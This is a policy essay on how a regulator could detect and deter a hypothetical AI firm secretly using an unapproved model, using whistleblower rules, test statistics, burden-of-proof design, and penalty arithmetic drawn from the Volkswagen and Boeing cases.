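The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects a wider group, including contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees and former workers as well as employees. The AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of that act. A confidentiality agreement cannot override these rights. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach generally has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive does not require governments to pay rewards.

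An agreement can still intimidate employees even if the law would not enforce it. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. It released them from those terms after the terms became public. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators. An approval should therefore list the resident inspectors among the people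 whom staff may lawfully tell.

Someone who reports a breach may also lose their career, and protection from dismissal does not make up for that. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, therefore pays for information. If an original tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant receives between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion since the program began, including one award of almost $279 million in 2023. Informants can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, and SEC rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to the agency.

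An engineer at Northgate could claim such a reward only if the firm had also broken securities law, for example by falsely assuring investors that it was meeting its approval conditions. Under a similar program for AI, the informant would receive between $3 million and $9 million for a 30-day violation, based on the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day. But an engineer with $10 million in Northgate shares might lose money by reporting if the news halved their value.

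Rewards also attract weak tips. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 financial year and made awards to 68 people, mostly for information from earlier years. An AI regulator would need staff who could quickly tell a secret deployment from an authorized test. Their job would be easier than that of inspectors with no tip, because an engineer who reports the use of N-2 can name the team, the tool and the week, and inspectors can ask for those records before anyone deletes them.

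## When is the evidence strong enough to act, and do the penalties deter?

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 AI services, 10 of which are breaching their approval conditions. The test catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant services. It will flag nine services that are in breach and about 50 that are not, so about 15 percent of the flagged services are in breach. If the regulator fined every firm whose service was flagged, it would mostly punish firms that had complied.

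### What a failed test is worth

The same calculation works for a single firm if the regulator uses odds:

odds of a breach after the test = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

At these rates, a failed test multiplies the odds of a breach by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If one service in 100 is in breach, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which is the same 15 percent. If an engineer's tip had already raised the chance of a breach to 50 percent, the failed test would raise it to 95 percent.

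A second failure would raise the chance of guilt from 15 percent to 77 percent, but only if the errors in the two tests are independent. Some false alarms have a lasting cause, such as an unusual type of chip. If 20 of the 50 honest services that failed did so for such a reason, they would fail every repeat, and a second failure would raise the chance only to about 28 percent. The regulator therefore learns more from a different kind of check, such as re-running logged requests, than from repeating the same test.

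Officials who test often should also expect honest firms to fail sometimes. If Northgate were honest and they tested it every month with a 5 percent false alarm rate, it would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year.

The evidence a regulator needs depends on the step it wants to take. A step is worth taking when the chance of guilt exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the step's cost if the firm is innocent and B is its benefit if the firm is guilty. Suppose that stopping a breach is worth $500 million to the public. Demanding logs might cost an innocent Northgate $1 million, so a 0.2 percent chance of guilt would justify the demand. Suspending N-1 for a week would cost the firm about $770 million in sales, so it would require a chance of about 61 percent. Nobody can measure the $500 million well, but the two thresholds are so far apart that one failed test will usually justify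 asking for logs and rarely justify a suspension.

### From a flag to a sanction

| Step | What the regulator does | Innocent explanations to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Checks its own test set-up and the approval file before telling anyone | A fault in the test; an update or trial that Northgate disclosed |
| Repeat test | Uses new prompts, new accounts and a different method on another day | Chance; a temporary fault at Northgate |
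| Demand for logs | Asks for the traffic, settings and change logs for named hours, and re-runs a sample | New chips or software that round numbers differently; a routing error |
| Inspection | Arrives unannounced, hashes the loaded models and interviews staff | A mistake by a few employees that managers had not noticed |
| Sanction | States the breach, hears Northgate's reply and sets the penalty | Anything new in the reply |

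The regulator can take the first two steps without telling Northgate. Northgate will realize it is under suspicion when the regulator demands its logs, so by then the regulator should already hold the hourly hashes that would reveal any later change to the records. Keeping quiet does mean that an honest firm with a broken filter would learn of the fault later. If the filter is meant to block dangerous requests, the regulator should probably warn the firm at once, even though a dishonest firm might then hide the evidence.

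The Volkswagen investigation followed nearly this sequence, but slowly. According to the timeline in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on "Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations"* (2015), researchers reported the high road emissions in May 2014, but California's regulators did not start testing the company's fix until May 2015. The regulators shared their results in July, and the company confessed on September 3, nearly 16 months after the first report.

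An explanation is useful to inspectors if it predicts something they can check. Volkswagen blamed technical problems, which its software update should have fixed but did not. If Northgate blames new chips, the regulator's copy of N-1 should show the same mismatch on those chips. If it blames a fault, its engineers should have recorded it before the regulator asked. Officials should also set a deadline for each step, perhaps two days for logs and two weeks for an explanation.

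A finding that comes too late leaves little to act on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models this problem for two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. Each country's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but under six months two years later. Deterring a rival that could catch up in 4.4 months would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one that needed 12. These figures rest on assumed values, and the model concerns governments, but Northgate's regulator has a similar problem. If N-2 helped the firm finish N-3 within three months, an inquiry as slow as the one into Volkswagen would end more than a year too late.

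### Who has to prove what

Northgate has to show that N-1 is safe before it is approved. After approval, either the regulator or Northgate has to prove whether Northgate is keeping the conditions, and whoever has that burden loses if the evidence is unclear. If the regulator has to prove everything, a firm can win by keeping poor records. But if the burden is entirely on Northgate, it must show that none of its 2,000 engineers ever used N-2 for ordinary work, which even an honest firm could not do.

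A workable compromise is for the regulator to prove a mismatch that chance and ordinary faults don't easily explain. Northgate would then have to account for it using records the approval required it to keep. In the Grok case, the Amsterdam court likewise expected the companies to show that their measures worked.

American car rules also put much of the burden on the manufacturer. According to the House memo, a company must list and justify every device that changes the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. In a letter of November 2, 2015, about Volkswagen's larger diesel engines, the California Air Resources Board (CARB, 2015) said the applications had neither described nor justified the device it had found. The cars therefore had no valid certificate. Volkswagen was still insisting that the larger engines were legal, according to Cars.com's timeline *VW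 Diesel Crisis*. Under a rule like this, if Northgate left a filter exemption out of its approval file, the omission would itself be a breach, and officials would not have to prove intent to deceive.

Missing records need similar treatment. If the penalty for losing logs were smaller than the penalty for using N-2, a guilty Northgate would be better off losing its logs. The law should therefore treat an unexplained gap as a breach and penalize it as heavily as the breach the records might have revealed. This would be harsh on a firm whose disks had failed, so the approval could require two copies in separate places and allow a small loss. Suppose Northgate handles a billion requests a day and may lose 10,000 log entries. If the missing entries are scattered across its servers, the likely cause is a fault, but if they all came from one corporate client, Northgate should have to explain why.

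A hostile agency could abuse these rules, a worry the Cato Institute has about AI regulators in general, so Northgate should be able to put its explanation to an independent judge within days. The rules should also apply only to penalties on the company. To imprison an engineer or executive, prosecutors would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a gap in the company's logs would not be enough.

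### What cheating has to cost

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of expected costs. A firm that cares only about money cheats if

gain from cheating > chance of being caught × penalty

"Caught" here means that the regulator detects the breach, proves it and imposes the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example under India's data protection law. Complying costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, while a breach could bring a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of another billion. The firm does better to comply if the combined chance of a breach, detection and punishment is above about 3 percent. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

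The penalties deter Northgate much less, because its gain is large compared with the fine. Suppose using N-2 three months early is worth $500 million. A fine of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, would come to $90 million over 90 days, so Northgate would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue, or $1.2 billion, would deter it only if the chance of punishment was above 42 percent (500/1,200). If the Commission usually imposed half the maximum, the chance would have to be above 83 percent.

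A regulator can also make the firm give up its profits from the breach, which lawyers call disgorgement. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for catching false claims in supply chains, gives the penalty needed to deter cheating with and without disgorgement. If *g* is the gain and *p* is the chance of detection, the penalty must exceed g/p when a cheat keeps the gain, but only g(1 − p)/p when a cheat who is caught has to return it. Disgorgement lowers the required penalty by *g*. At a 30 percent chance of detection, the smallest fine that deters Northgate falls from about $1.67 billion to $1.17 billion.

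The table compares several combinations on the assumptions that a six-month delay in approving Northgate's next model would cost $2 billion in profit and that a suspension would cost all of N-1's sales. The second assumption somewhat overstates the loss, because the idle chips could do other work.

| What Northgate faces if caught | Total cost | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
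| $1 million a day for 90 days | $0.09 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
| Fine of 3 percent of revenue | $1.2 billion | 42% |
| That fine, plus disgorgement of the $500 million | $1.7 billion | 29% |
| That fine, plus a six-month delay to its next model | $3.2 billion | 16% |
| That fine, plus a 30-day suspension of N-1 | $4.5 billion | 11% |

For the 3 percent fine alone to deter the breach, the chance of being fined would have to be 42 percent over three months, or about 16 percent a month. If 500 engineers knew about N-2 and each had a 0.05 percent chance of reporting it in any month, a tenth of the rate assumed earlier, the chance of at least one report would be 22 percent a month. That would be enough if a report always led to a fine. Breaches that only a few people know about are harder to deter. Suppose Northgate earns $50 million by exempting one customer from the filter for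 three months, and five people know. Even at the higher reporting rate assumed earlier, the chance that one of them tells the regulator is about 7 percent, so the penalty would have to be about $690 million to deter the breach.

Raising fines costs a regulator much less than hiring inspectors, but harsh penalties also fall on firms that fail tests by mistake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models an organization that audits people and punishes cheats. If the organization ignores the harm of false accusations, it chooses the harshest penalty and the fewest audits. If it counts that harm, which the paper assumes grows faster than the penalty, the best penalty no longer depends on how much people gain by cheating. If that gain doubles, the organization should double its chance of detecting cheats and keep the penalty the same.

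For Northgate, that would mean raising the chance of punishment from 42 to 83 percent if early use of N-2 became worth $1 billion. If the gain exceeded $1.2 billion, even certain punishment would not deter the firm. Secret use of a model that speeds up AI research could plausibly be worth more than that.

### Losing the next approval

Firms may fear losing future approvals more than fines. Carpenter and Ezell made this point about drug companies, and *Certified Safe* extends it to AI, where newer models overtake the best ones within about a year. A firm that cheated could face slower, stricter and more expensive approvals, and would quickly fall behind its competitors.

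The 737 MAX is a counterexample. Boeing depended heavily on the FAA's approval, yet prosecutors charged it in 2021 with misleading the agency about a new automated flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) notes that Boeing had presented the plane as an update that would need little extra pilot training, which appealed to airlines.

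The criminal case ended without a conviction. Boeing settled in 2021, and prosecutors decided in 2024 that it had broken the terms. It then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected that deal. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped the charge in return for a further $1.1 billion in payments and investments. According to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), the judge said this agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but he had no authority to block it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026.

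Boeing did lose time. It had planned to bring the larger MAX 10 into service in 2020, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX-10 Deliveries*, but the FAA approved it only in October 2026. Technical problems caused some of the delay, so it is unclear how much came from lost trust. Airlines mostly waited, and KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports 1,555 undelivered orders from more than 30 customers.

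Salvador anticipates this objection and suggests that Boeing was tempted because aircraft makers need approval for new designs less often than AI firms would. That seems right but incomplete. Airlines also had few alternatives to Boeing, while many of Northgate's customers could switch to another company's model within weeks. But Northgate could still build its next model during a delayed approval, even though it couldn't sell it. If N-2 was secretly helping with the research, the firm could use the delay to get further ahead.

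The Volkswagen case suggests that withholding approval works better for getting a confession than for preventing the offense. The company admitted cheating only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels, as Associated Press' *VW executive* (2015) reported. The refusal produced a confession within weeks, after more than a year of excuses. Yet Volkswagen had needed a new approval every year since 2009 and had cheated every time. Its managers presumably thought they were so unlikely to be caught that even a huge penalty didn't deter them.

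### Choosing a sanction

Suspension is the heaviest penalty for a firm with one main product, but much of the cost falls on customers. In its 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed to pay airlines $1.77 billion and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, according to American Machinist. Losing an AI service might be just as disruptive. If 100,000 businesses had built software on N-1 and each spent $20,000 moving to another model, the total would be $2 billion, more than the largest EU fine on Northgate.

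A regulator that knows this may be reluctant to suspend a popular model, and the firm may count on that. The threat of suspension would be more believable if the approval required Northgate to keep an older approved model ready to take over. Customers would get weaker answers for a month, but their software would keep working.

Regulators can also restrict a firm without cutting off its existing users. When Volkswagen's cheating became public, owners could still drive and resell their cars, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, and the company told its dealers to stop selling new ones. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 jets a month. It raised the cap to 42 nearly two years later, The Independent's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* reported. For Northgate,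 the equivalents would be a ban on new customers or a cap on traffic.

The FAA also took away Boeing's right to issue the final safety certificates for its own MAX planes in 2019. From September 2025 the agency and the company issued certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA compared the results for eight months before restoring the right in full in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). A regulator could likewise stop Northgate from patching its filter without permission, then let the firm approve every other patch itself and compare those patches with the ones officials had checked. This would punish a firm for abusing trust, with little effect on its customers beyond slower patches.

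A recall is simple for a service that runs on Northgate's own computers, because the firm can replace a bad version for everyone at once. Recalling Volkswagen's cars took much longer. According to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*, California gave the company 45 business days to propose a recall and rejected its first plan. Regulators did not approve a repair for the oldest engines until July 2017, nearly two years after the confession. Northgate would have a similar problem if clients held copies of N-1's weights on their own servers. Recalling the work of N-2 might not even be possible, because thousands of pieces of its code could be in Northgate's products.

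Disgorgement has the same weakness. Northgate could hand over $500 million, but it would keep what its engineers had learned from N-2 and any improvements to N-3. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission has dealt with this in privacy cases by making companies, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021, delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. Deleting N-3 would remove most of the advantage, but the regulator would first have to prove that N-2 had helped to build N-3.

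A firm that used a model secretly and internally would also avoid the largest costs Volkswagen faced. *VW Diesel Crisis* puts the scandal's total cost at $30 billion, of which the criminal fine was $2.8 billion. Most of the rest went on buying back and repairing cars, compensating owners and settling other claims. In the Boeing settlement, too, the criminal penalty was about a tenth of the total. Northgate would have no N-2 customers to compensate, so the fine would be most of what it paid. Fines for secret use therefore need to be much larger than the criminal fines in those cases.

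How a law counts violations can matter as much as the fine for each one. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. American law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each Volkswagen car, which could have come to $18 billion. An approval law could count every swapped answer, or every employee's use of N-2, as a separate violation.

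Fines on a company also don't frighten managers who expect to collect a bonus and leave before the fine arrives, but prison does. A federal judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had led Volkswagen's efforts to conceal the cheating from American regulators, to seven years. James Liang, an engineer who cooperated with investigators, got 40 months, more than prosecutors had asked for. Six other indicted employees stayed outside the United States. At Boeing, a jury in 2022 acquitted the only employee prosecutors had charged over the MAX, a former chief technical pilot. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the safety problems behind the 2024 accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

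Prosecutors find it hard to show which executive knew what. An approval could make this easier by requiring a named Northgate executive to sign a monthly statement that N-2 was used only for evaluation, much as American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002. That executive would commit an offense by signing a false statement. The threat of prison could also make engineers afraid to admit that they had used N-2, so the law should offer immunity to the first employee who reports a breach.
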